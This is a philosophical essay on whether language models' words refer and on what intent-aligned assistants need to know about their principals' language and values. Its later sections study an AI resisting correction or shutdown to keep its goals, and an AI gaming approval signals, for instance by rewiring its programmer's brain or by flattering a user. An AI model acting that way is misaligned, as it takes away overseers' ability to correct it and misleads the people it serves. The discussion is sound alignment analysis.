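The gardener and his client learned the word "elm" from much the same people. A language model, a computer system trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, also learned "elm" from people, but mostly from their writing. If externalists are right, the client can ask for an elm without being able to recognize one. Perhaps a model can likewise use "elm" to mean elms without ever having encountered a tree.

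### Luke, the ants and Peano

In *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) adapt a comparison from Putnam. Ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

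Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His one substantive belief about Peano is therefore true of Gödel instead, and he couldn't tell the two men apart, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the word's natural history. Unlike the ants' tracks, Luke's word belongs to a chain of uses that runs from Peano through other speakers to the article and then to him.

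Suppose that developers train a model on the same article and it produces the same false sentence. People often argue that the model's words don't refer to anything because it has only received strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it stands for. The model has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke has never had any contact with Peano either. And people wrote the training text to talk about apples and Peano, so its strings have a history that connects them to those things, even if the model has no access to that history.

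Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. The example is persuasive that isolation doesn't prevent someone from referring, but it is less persuasive about models, because Izzy is human and readers will naturally assume that he wants to get out. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the relevant way. Their evidence that it does is mainly that it interacts with people in apparently ordinary ways, and they don't claim to have proved that its words refer.

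### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that on Kripke's account, acquiring a word from other people is therefore not enough to keep its reference, because the speaker's intention is part of what links each use to the one before.

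Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such condition is plausible but argue that it must not demand much. Luke can't be required to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since the person who fits them is Gödel. Nor does he need to think about speech communities, which small children never do. On their view, he needs only an implicit intention to use the word as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

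Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. They first argue that words need intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she is talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If it is false, the meaning of "bat" must depend on what she intended.

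Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that nothing inside a model could play the role of Sita's intention. A model breaks text into tokens, short strings of characters that may not be whole words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. They say "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or baseball. Training also rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens.

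The claim about vectors holds only for the first stage of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that modern models repeatedly replace each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, so "bank" in a passage about rivers ends up with a different vector from "bank" in a passage about loans. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of an earlier model, BERT, in which the vectors for different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. A model can therefore distinguish which kind of bat a passage is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing makes one of these clusters stand for animals rather than just a pattern in text, but that is the original worry about symbols and the world, which the appeal to natural history was supposed to answer.

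Leaving a naming practice may take an intention, as it does for the aardvark's owner, but staying in one must take more than not intending to leave. A parrot that picks up "Peano" has no new use in mind, yet few people would say that it is talking about a mathematician. A model can do much more with the word, such as answer questions about Peano and rephrase its answers. The dispute is over whether these abilities amount to following other people's usage or only resemble it.

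### Water and oxygen

Ostertag's main argument is that a word's history couldn't settle its reference even if intentions were unnecessary. History can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because there has never been any XYZ around here, but it can't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has encountered contained oxygen, so the chain of uses leads back to oxygen as well as to H2O.

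It might help to add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who wouldn't call pure oxygen "water", but chemists' own standards vary. They ask for glasses of drinking water, which is far from pure. In the laboratory, a chemist who needs warm water to heat a flask will accept an ordinary mixture of isotopes, while one doing an isotopically sensitive experiment may not. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses in the right contexts, and Ostertag doubts that a theory that appeals only to history can explain how they do it.

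This is a good objection to the view that history alone fixes reference, although Ostertag acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse that view. The problem isn't specific to models. Whatever made "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen did so long before Luke was born, and he doesn't have to do it again to use the word. If a model can borrow the word, it shouldn't have to either. So the question is still what borrowing requires. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to usage, but he doubts that either is true.

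### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and natural kind terms. It is unclear what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, and "here" requires a speaker who has a location. The objection fairly limits arguments that rely on causal chains, but Burge's argument also covered words such as "contract", where common usage matters even though there is no original sample.

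Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words don't refer at all. People refer, using their internal models of the world, and they understand one another because their idiolects overlap enough. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' tracks give a reader exactly the same data, but the reader suspects that someone meant something by the message. Language models lack the mental structures that allow people to refer, so they can't refer.

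Baggio and Murphy ask whether a model trained only on ants' tracks that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think the answer is obvious, presumably meaning that it wouldn't. Externalists can agree, since nobody ever used those tracks to talk about anything. The example may even support externalism, because if the two models were identical inside but only the Wikipedia model's sentences were about Peano, the difference would have to lie in where their training data came from.

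Denying that models' words refer also raises a problem, which Baggio and Murphy recognize. If "Peano" in a model-written biography refers to nobody, it is hard to say that the biography gets anything wrong about Peano. They suggest that an output can be about a subject without the model referring to it. On this view, a model's summary of research on electrons would be about electrons because the same sentences would be if a person had written them.

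### Meaning without mental states

Other philosophers try to explain what a model's words mean without appealing to the model's intentions. Grindrod draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add information about it to the practice, while consumers rely on information supplied by others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, since they have stored much of the public information associated with a name and can use it flexibly. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to drop that requirement.

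Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, on which people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to both speaker and hearer. A particular use gets its meaning from this history of reproduction, regardless of what is in the mind of whoever produces it. A model outputs "elm" partly because people have found the word useful for telling each other about elms, and the model learned the resulting patterns in training. The word's usefulness does not help explain why some ants walked in the shape of its letters.

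Grindrod says that models are only ever consumers, because they never deal with the things themselves, but this is too strong for models that can process images. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. Both text about the bridge and pictures of it triggered the pattern, and a photograph is a more direct link to a bridge than a description is.

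Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that existing externalist theories are tailored too closely to humans. Kripke's account begins with a kind of baptism, in which someone gives a thing its name, and no machine does that. Cappelen and Dever propose asking what the baptism accomplishes and what might accomplish the same for a machine. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550, too low for her to get a mortgage. They think that examining the network's calculations to find out why "550" is about credit risk is like examining a banknote's molecules to find out why it is valuable. They find the answer in how people trained the system. Programmers gave it past cases they had labeled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted it until its outputs matched the labels.

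Suppose a programmer, Pat, mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". It is then hard to say whether the system's output stands for being high risk, as Pat intended, or for being either high risk or one of those three people, which is true of everyone Pat labeled "high risk". Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing the theory that gives the interpreters the most knowledge. If Pat's intention determines what the output means, then its meaning still depends on an intention, though it is Pat's rather than the machine's.

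Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to a related proposal by Cappelen and Dever, that a name used by a system can refer to the main source of the information associated with that name in the system's training. They argue that if most of the text containing "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, a model that reports another Muhammad's credit score would be talking about the boxer. The objection is strong if a name must have one source for all its uses, but weaker if the surrounding conversation can determine which of several naming practices a use belongs to.

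### Having information about what people mean

The debate so far is about whether a model means by a word what the community means by it. This is a separate question from whether the model has information about what the community means, since either can be true without the other. Luke, for example, means Peano by "Peano" but knows almost nothing about him. Conversely, a linguist can compile an accurate dictionary of a language without ever using its words to say anything.

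Someone who consults a model may need only the information. If the client asks which saplings in a catalogue are elms, an answer is good if it lists the right trees when she reads it as English, whether or not the model meant anything by it. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people can learn from models' outputs. Readers interpret the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't make assertions but suggests that they might be like reliable clocks. People can learn the time from a clock, although it doesn't tell them the time in the way another person would.

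A model also has access to more than the client does, because its training text includes what botanists have written. A second model trained on text from the town where everyone uses "elm" to mean beech would end up in a different internal state from the first, because books there would describe "elms" as having smooth gray bark. The two clients could be duplicates only because neither knew much about trees, whereas two models trained on everything their communities had written would be duplicates only if the difference in usage had left no trace in writing, as with "water" on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750.

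Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but completely different meanings, and produces text with the same statistical properties as English text. A model trained on that text would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They use the case to argue that models respond to statistical patterns and not to whether text is intelligible. If such a case is possible, speakers of either language could also read the model's answers in their own language. An answer that was accurate when read in one language would presumably be as accurate when read in the other, at least to the extent that the patterns in both bodies of text reflected the facts.

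A model can have information about how a word is used and still fail to apply it. Suppose a user asks which exercises will stop the arthritis in her thigh from spreading. A model that can define "arthritis" correctly when asked could still accept her mistake and list exercises. A better answer would correct her, as the doctor corrected Burge's patient. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment on an early model, GPT-J, that illustrates how patchy such information can be. Researchers altered the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not supply the tower's name when given the words "Rome has a tower called".

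A researcher could separate the two abilities by asking a model for a word's definition in one conversation and asking it a question that misuses the word in another. A model that passed only the first test would have the information but not use it. The researcher should also include users who are plainly speaking loosely, as Burge's patient might when complaining to his brother, because a model that corrected everyone would do well on the mistaken questions without taking account of what each user meant.

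### Reading a model's internal states

Externalism also matters to people who want to know a model's goals. Chalmers proposes a long-term project of building "thought logs", which would list a system's goals and judgments over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move would win. A log would need to record more than which concepts are active, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represented killing humans or not killing them.

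If externalism is true, even complete knowledge of a system's computations may not be enough to determine what belongs in its log. Chalmers offers three responses. Interpreters could take facts about the system's surroundings into account, although it isn't obvious which facts they need, and some may be unknown. They could instead record only narrow content. Or they could use facts about the surroundings where these are available and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here."

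As with people, narrow content may be enough to predict what a model will do but not to check whether its goal matches a request for an elm. Models are easier to interpret than people in one respect, because a developer can search the training text to see how its writers used a word, while nobody can recover every conversation from which the client learned her words.

### When models' words become part of common usage

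Models might also change the community's usage, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Grindrod allows that a consumer with enough influence can alter a naming practice, as a historian might by spreading a falsehood about Aristotle. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if experts help to determine what words mean, artificial experts could do so too. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) develops the idea further, arguing that if Putnam and Burge are right that meaning depends partly on social practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can change what words mean. The technology's outputs need not mean anything in themselves, as long as people treat them as meaningful.

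Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that a text changes usage only if people adopt a phrase or distinction from it and that phrase stays in circulation, for example because an institution puts it in a template. To measure the effect, researchers would also have to estimate how usage would have changed anyway. Liapis and Panagopoulos expect models to differ from ordinary innovators because so many people use the same few systems, which can push usage in the same direction everywhere at once.

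They add that small effects can accumulate. Suppose 40 percent of a community's texts use "arthritis" for the wider class of ailments, and each year text from models, which always use the narrow sense, replaces 5 percent of the text in circulation. If human writers reproduce the existing mix, the wider sense's share after *t* years is 40 × 0.95^*t* percent. After 14 years it is about 19.5 percent, less than half its original share, although the change in any one year was hardly noticeable.

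Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and were helping to write roughly 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. They also cite a study reporting that words typical of models have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. These figures make it plausible that models influence usage, but as Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge, such findings don't yet concern what words mean. A person can start using an adjective that is common in chatbot output without changing what any word applies to.

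A use can become common without becoming correct. If models never corrected patients who mentioned arthritis in the thigh, more people might talk that way, but they would still be mistaken until doctors, dictionaries and other speakers began to accept the wider use. Models trained on medical text might instead correct patients and preserve the narrow sense. Usage would then appear unchanged, although the models would be helping to maintain it.

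If a child learns "elm" from a chatbot, it is harder to set aside the question of whether models' words refer. On Kripke's account, she must intend to use the word as her source did. If the chatbot's word referred to nothing, it seems that hers would refer to nothing either, although she could talk about elms with her parents as well as any other child. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she is deferring to English speakers in general. That is plausible, but it means that she can learn a word that refers to elms from a machine that means nothing by it.

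## An assistant that serves one person

Developers of AI assistants have to decide what their systems should aim at. They could try to make a system that pursues human values in general, or one that tries to do what its principal, the person it acts for, wants. The second approach is called intent alignment.

If the four-step argument is right, nobody can do what a person intends without modeling that person's linguistic community, so serving one person takes more work than it seems to. If learning how a community uses words also meant learning what the community values, intent alignment might save developers very little work.

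### Why aim at one person's instructions

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2024 that it would be easier to make advanced AI follow instructions than to give it human values. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd is less optimistic about how easy this would be but more confident that developers will try it. The approach lets them keep control of what they build. It also leaves more room for mistakes on the first attempt, because people can tell the system to stop or to report honestly on its own aims. Herd is cautious partly because developers already train models to do other things, such as refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, which can conflict with following instructions.

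An older worry is that understanding instructions might be no easier than understanding values. To work out what a speaker means, a listener often has to guess what the speaker wants, so a general ability to interpret speech might include the ability to work out people's preferences. Language might even be harder to learn than values if it varies more between groups. Herd says current models seldom fail to follow instructions, which gives some reason for optimism, but most everyday instructions are not very hard to interpret.

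LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. Parents produce agents of human-level intelligence whose values may differ from their own and whom they can't fully control, and they pass on their norms and goals largely by talking. Simple signals are enough to align simple values, but people can combine words to describe a goal as precisely as they like. LaCroix contrasts this with a machine learning system's objective function, the formula its training optimizes, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. This is a good reason to give an assistant a command of its principal's language, but not a theory of what makes the words mean what they do, since parents and children manage without one.

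### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He intends this *de dicto*, meaning that the description "what H wants" is part of what the AI is aiming at. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H actually prefers oranges. On a *de re* reading, which concerns the thing H in fact wants, the assistant is not trying to do what H wants, because it is trying to buy apples and H wants oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant is trying to get whatever H wants and is wrong about what that is, so Christiano would call it aligned.

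The same goes for an assistant that learned English in the town where everyone uses "elm" to mean beech. If the gardener's client asks it for an elm and it orders a beech, it has misunderstood her, but it was trying to get her what she wanted. Christiano says that knowing more about H makes an assistant better, not more aligned. Step 2 of the four-step argument, that doing what people intend requires knowing what they intend, is therefore about whether an assistant succeeds, since it can try without knowing. Even if the other steps were sound, the argument would show that an assistant needs a model of the linguistic community to be competent, not to be aligned.

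Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he thinks the problems it would add are less urgent and call for different methods. The distinction also makes a practical difference, even though the client gets a beech either way. An assistant aiming at whatever the client wants has a reason to ask her and to change its plan when she objects, which an assistant simply aiming at beeches lacks.

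Christiano admits that "what H wants" needs clarifying before anyone can build such a system. An externalist might add that the system needs our concept of wanting. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, raise this problem for Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. If a system had no concept of injury, nobody could give it that law. They suggest looking for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to ours, perhaps because facts about human flourishing help determine that concept's content. The problem is probably smaller for a system that learned its words from human writing, but it still applies to an instruction to do whatever the user wants.

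### Goals that reach beyond the assistant's beliefs

An assistant that aims at whatever its principal wants can be wrong about its own goal. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed an AI design with this property, called "external reference semantics". The system would treat its top-level goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, and its programmers' statements as evidence about that thing.

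His reason was that a system with fixed goals has a motive to resist correction. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete one. Judged by its present goals, refusing is better, because it can then expect its future self to pursue all three goals instead of two. But if the three goals are only its best guess at what the programmers had in mind, their wish to delete one is evidence that the guess was wrong, and keeping that goal would defeat the purpose of doing what they intended.

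Under this design, an assistant's current description of its goal could be wrong, much as Putnam thought Archimedes could be wrong about what was gold.

Yudkowsky warned that in a careless version, where certain signals merely made the system's goals stronger or weaker, the system would end up pursuing the signals. In one of his imaginary conversations, an AI decides that its real goal is for its programmer to be satisfied and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain. A milder failure would be an assistant that treats a user's thanks as the goal instead of as evidence. It could please Burge's patient by agreeing that his arthritis has spread.

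Wentworth describes a matching difficulty on the human side in *The Pointers Problem*. People want the world to be a certain way, not just to look that way. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but she doesn't notice a genocide that received no coverage. The AI might conclude that she prefers unreported genocides, when she wants there to be none. Yet people's wishes also depend on their own ideas of what the world contains. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI that adopts her picture of the world will be mistaken, and one that relies on its own will find nothing that her wish is about.

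"The arthritis in my thigh" is a bit like the ghosts, because nothing in the patient's thigh fits the description. Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied to Wentworth that AI designers shouldn't impose a general solution, because people often discover that something they cared about doesn't exist and have views about how to adjust. An AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases. Burge's patient has such a view, since he gives up his own account of his pain when the doctor corrects it.

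Externalism offers an account of what "elm" refers to even when the speaker can't tell. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* describes a search through the philosophy of reference for a method that an AI could use to interpret sentences. It reports finding little, since most of that literature is about what sentences refer to, not how to interpret them. That fairly describes Putnam and Burge, who explain what makes the client's wish a wish for an elm but don't help a gardener recognize one.

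### One request worked through

Suppose Burge's patient types this request to an assistant: "Find the best treatment for the arthritis in my thigh."

If the assistant takes "arthritis" in its common meaning, there is nothing to find, because arthritis doesn't occur in the thigh. It could say so and stop, which would be accurate but unhelpful. Or it could ignore the last three words and list treatments for arthritis, which might suit his wrists but have nothing to do with his thigh.

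The assistant could instead interpret the word as the patient seems to use it, and look for treatments for a rheumatoid ailment of the thigh. This relies on his guess about the cause of the pain, although it sounds more accommodating. He may have strained a muscle, or he may even have arthritis in his hip, which often causes pain in the thigh.

On both readings, the patient's diagnosis is part of the order. The doctor in Burge's story treats it as a belief that might be false. Correcting it helps because the patient wants the treatment to get rid of his pain, and he still wants that after he is corrected. He then asks what is wrong with his thigh, which is what he needed to ask in the first place. An assistant could do much the same by telling him that arthritis affects only joints, asking about the pain and suggesting an examination.

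The table lists what the assistant would need to know to handle the request well.

| What the assistant needs to know | How it could find out |
|---|---|
| what "arthritis" covers in ordinary and medical usage | from its training, a dictionary or a medical reference |
| whether the patient relies on that usage | by correcting him and seeing whether he gives up the word or the belief |
| what is causing the pain | from a doctor who examines him |
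| what he means by "best": most effective, cheapest or fewest side effects | by asking him |
| which other medicines he takes | by asking him or checking his records |

Only the first two rows concern anyone's use of the word "arthritis", and the first is the easiest to fill in. Most of what the assistant lacks is medical knowledge or information about this man.

It also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Christiano says that this should depend on how important the decision is to the person, how confident the assistant is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. In a simple case, let *p* be the probability that its guess is right, *L* the cost to the user if the guess is wrong, and *c* the cost of answering the question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

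(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the assistant is 80 percent confident that "best" means most effective whatever the price. If it is wrong, the patient will waste an hour reading about treatments he can't afford. The expected loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, and answering a question takes him half a minute, so the assistant should ask. If it is also 80 percent confident that he wants the list in alphabetical order, a wrong guess wastes perhaps one minute. The expected loss is then 0.2 minutes, so it should send the list without asking.

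The rule is only as good as its estimates. An assistant that was certain arthritis could occur in the thigh would set *p* at 1 and never ask. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded, as the example of the woman who wanted baking soda showed.

If the same message came from Burge's second community, where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints, correcting the patient would be a mistake, because what he said may well be true. An assistant trained only on text from the first community would probably correct him. To avoid this, it would need to know at least that people in his community use the word more broadly.

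### How the four steps fare

The request gives some support to step 1, the claim that a community's usage partly fixes what its members intend. The patient relies on other people for the meaning of "arthritis", but perhaps not for the meaning of "best". Even if Burge is right about the patient, step 1 holds only for some of the words in a request.

An assistant doesn't always need as much knowledge as step 2 requires. If two readings are still possible and one action would satisfy both, the assistant doesn't need to find out which is right. For example, a leaflet that covered the joint disease and the wider class of ailments in separate sections would probably satisfy a patient from either community.

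Step 3, the principle that knowing a content requires modeling whatever fixes it, has already failed as a general claim about self-knowledge, and it is little more plausible for assistants. Like the gardener, an assistant that uses "elm" as the client does can pass on her order. If it doesn't know the word well enough, it can consult a botanist without working out why botanists' usage counts.

Step 4 is interesting only if it requires more than a command of the language, which everyone agrees an assistant needs. It might require, for example, a representation of who defers to whom. Someone might reply that a language model is already a model of a linguistic community, because developers trained it to predict what members of that community write. In that sense, step 4 may be true of any assistant that understands requests in English, but then it requires only a command of the language. The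 gardener has that too, and nobody would tell him to study his client's linguistic community before planting her tree.

The assistant can learn from the client's answers whether she is relying on other people's usage, but not what that usage is. It can ask her what the tree is for, or whether she would mind a beech. But it can't usefully show her photographs of the two trees and ask which one she meant, because she can't tell them apart.

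An assistant does sometimes need to study how a particular group talks. The most obvious case is a group whose usage it has never learned, such as the rabbit breeders who counted 1,200 as a thousand, or the household in which "mother" referred to a man's wife. Large amounts of ordinary English text would make the assistant confident of the wrong answer here.

Contested usage is another such case. If a user asks for a vegetarian restaurant, and some of her friends count fish as vegetarian while others don't, a dictionary may record both uses without showing which one she relies on. Authority can also be divided among several principals, and Herd leaves open how a system should handle their conflicting instructions. The British and American officers who argued about whether to "table" a paper agreed about what to do, but their instructions would have seemed to conflict.

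The best example for step 3 may be a phrase with no agreed experts, such as "smart casual", whose use varies between offices, towns and generations. Suppose a guest sees the phrase on an invitation and asks an assistant to choose her clothes. She wants to wear whatever the host's circle would call smart casual, so the assistant has to find out how those people use the phrase, perhaps from photographs of their earlier parties.

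Cappelen and Dever distinguish two kinds of deference that help explain why this case is unusual. They imagine people adopting the word "gloobish" for a feature that an AI system detects. The word could mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out", which makes reliance on the system part of its meaning. Or it could mean the feature itself, in which case the reliance explains only how the word got its meaning. The guest's wish is of the first kind, because it is partly about what other people call things. The father who hopes that his daughter will never get arthritis is thinking about a disease, so an assistant that knows about the disease can help him without considering who named it.

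### From a community's words to its values

Even if an assistant has to learn how a community uses its words, that doesn't mean it must also learn the community's values or serve them. The assistant can learn that "arthritis" covers only joint disease without learning whether to spend money on arthritis research or how much pain is worth enduring to avoid a drug's side effects. Two communities could use the word in exactly the same way and disagree about both.

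Words such as "fair" and "safe" are harder, because they seem to carry values. If a mother asks an assistant to divide her property fairly among her children, it can't simply look up what "fair" covers. Looking it up would be possible in principle on a view that Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute to the philosopher Richard Boyd. On this view, moral words work much like "water", and each refers to the natural property that causally regulates people's use of it. Roughly, a property regulates a word if processes such as deference to experts tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

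Horgan and Timmons object to the causal theory with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes the experiment, then defends the theory against it. On Earth, the property of producing the most happiness regulates the word "good". On Moral Twin Earth, a property from Kantian ethics regulates it instead, that of being an act one could will as a universal law. Both communities use the word to guide decisions and to praise or blame. If "good" worked like "water", an Earthling who called an act good and a Twin Earthling who denied it would be talking about different things and could both be right, but they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear.

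Several philosophers have defended theories of this kind. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli argues that the example loses its force once its missing details are filled in. He also suggests that the two groups could disagree about what to do even if their moral words differ in meaning. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special trouble for another theory, analytic naturalism. Janice Dowell doubts that ordinary speakers are good at judging whether speakers of an imaginary language disagree with them.

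Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids that doubt with a story about a single person. An injured astronaut wakes up among aliens who don't know which of two planets she comes from. A nurse asks her whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and she thinks it would be wrong. The nurse then learns that she comes from the planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral words and most people would push the man. Her contrary judgment probably results from brain damage.

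Sinhababu thinks this news doesn't settle whether pushing the man is right. If she had learned instead that XYZ regulated "water" on her planet, she should have accepted that water was XYZ. He adds that if racism and sexism turned out to have been the main influences on moral words throughout history, we wouldn't conclude that racism and sexism were right.

The correction test from the discussion of malapropisms, which checks whether a corrected speaker gives up the word or the plan, supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone tells the mother that in her town a "fair" division leaves the house to the eldest son. She may keep both the word and her plan, and say that the townspeople are wrong about what is fair. She understands the local usage, but she doesn't let it determine what she is asking for.

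An assistant that divided her property by local custom would therefore have misunderstood her, even with an excellent model of her linguistic community. It would do better to ask what she considers fair. She might also want its opinion on what really is fair, and then information about usage won't be enough. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual (2026)* extends the point to someone who knows all the truths about what is good and about what the twins call "good", but who could still wonder which of them to act on.

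People do sometimes use evaluative words deferentially. A patient who asks for the safe dose of a painkiller probably wants the dose that pharmacists consider safe, and he would accept their correction. But "safe" often leaves something for the speaker to decide. Experts can tell a cyclist how many accidents happen on each route, but she has to decide how much risk to accept with a child on the back of her bike. The more a word leaves to the speaker's own judgment, the less an assistant can learn about what she wants by surveying how other people use it.

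### What she asked for and how she wants it done

The client asked for an elm by the gate. She presumably also wants the gardener not to cut through the water pipe, spend her savings on a rare variety or dig up her roses to make room. These wishes aren't part of the content of her request, since an elm by the gate would fulfill it whatever happened to the roses. Externalism doesn't account for them either, because her duplicate in the other town asked for a different tree but feels the same about her own roses.

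A reply to Herd uses wishes of this kind to argue that instruction-following doesn't avoid the problem of values. We want a system that does what we mean, and what we mean depends on what we value. So a system that followed instructions perfectly would have to understand its principal's values perfectly and act on them, and it might as well have those values itself.

Another participant in the discussion answers that people's values allow conflicting interpretations. If someone keeps trying and failing to quit smoking, one can describe either the smoking or the attempts to quit as the mistake. When a person asks for coffee, a system that takes a lot of initiative might reorganize her life so that she sleeps better and no longer wants any, while one that takes less would bring the coffee. Her other values might not settle which response is right without a further preference about how much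 initiative the system should take.

Herd agrees that perfect instruction-following would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values, but argues that an approximate understanding may be enough in practice. The principal can explain as much as necessary, and the system can ask questions. The principal could also give it a standing instruction to check before doing anything they might hate. This seems right for most of what people ask of a gardener, who doesn't know all his client's values but knows to ask before touching the roses.

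Small error rates add up over many requests. Herd thinks that even one failure in a thousand would be far too many, although a system with several layers of checks might tolerate more. If each request has an independent 0.1 percent chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Checking lowers this figure only if it happens when the system would otherwise fail, and the system may register no uncertainty in those cases, as with the assistant that was certain about arthritis in the thigh.

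A system might also have a reason not to accept the answer. Herd points out that if its strongest goal is to carry out its last instruction, a change of instructions would prevent it from succeeding. It could then try to avoid being corrected, which is the problem Yudkowsky's design was meant to solve. Herd suggests making it the system's top goal to follow future instructions, but a system that has been shut down can't follow any, so it might resist shutdown. Ranking shutdown first, future instructions second and the current task third could help, though Herd says this feels like "a clumsy hack".

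A different objection concerns other people's interests. A principal can understand exactly what she is asking for, confirm it when the system checks, and still be asking for something that would hurt her neighbors. According to one reply to Herd, a list of forbidden actions can't handle such requests, so the system has to weigh the consequences for others, which requires an understanding of human values. Herd expects developers to combine instruction-following with value alignment and hopes that the first can be a stepping stone to the second. If the objection is right, an assistant needs to understand values beyond its principal's because its actions affect other people, not because those people helped to fix the meaning of her words.
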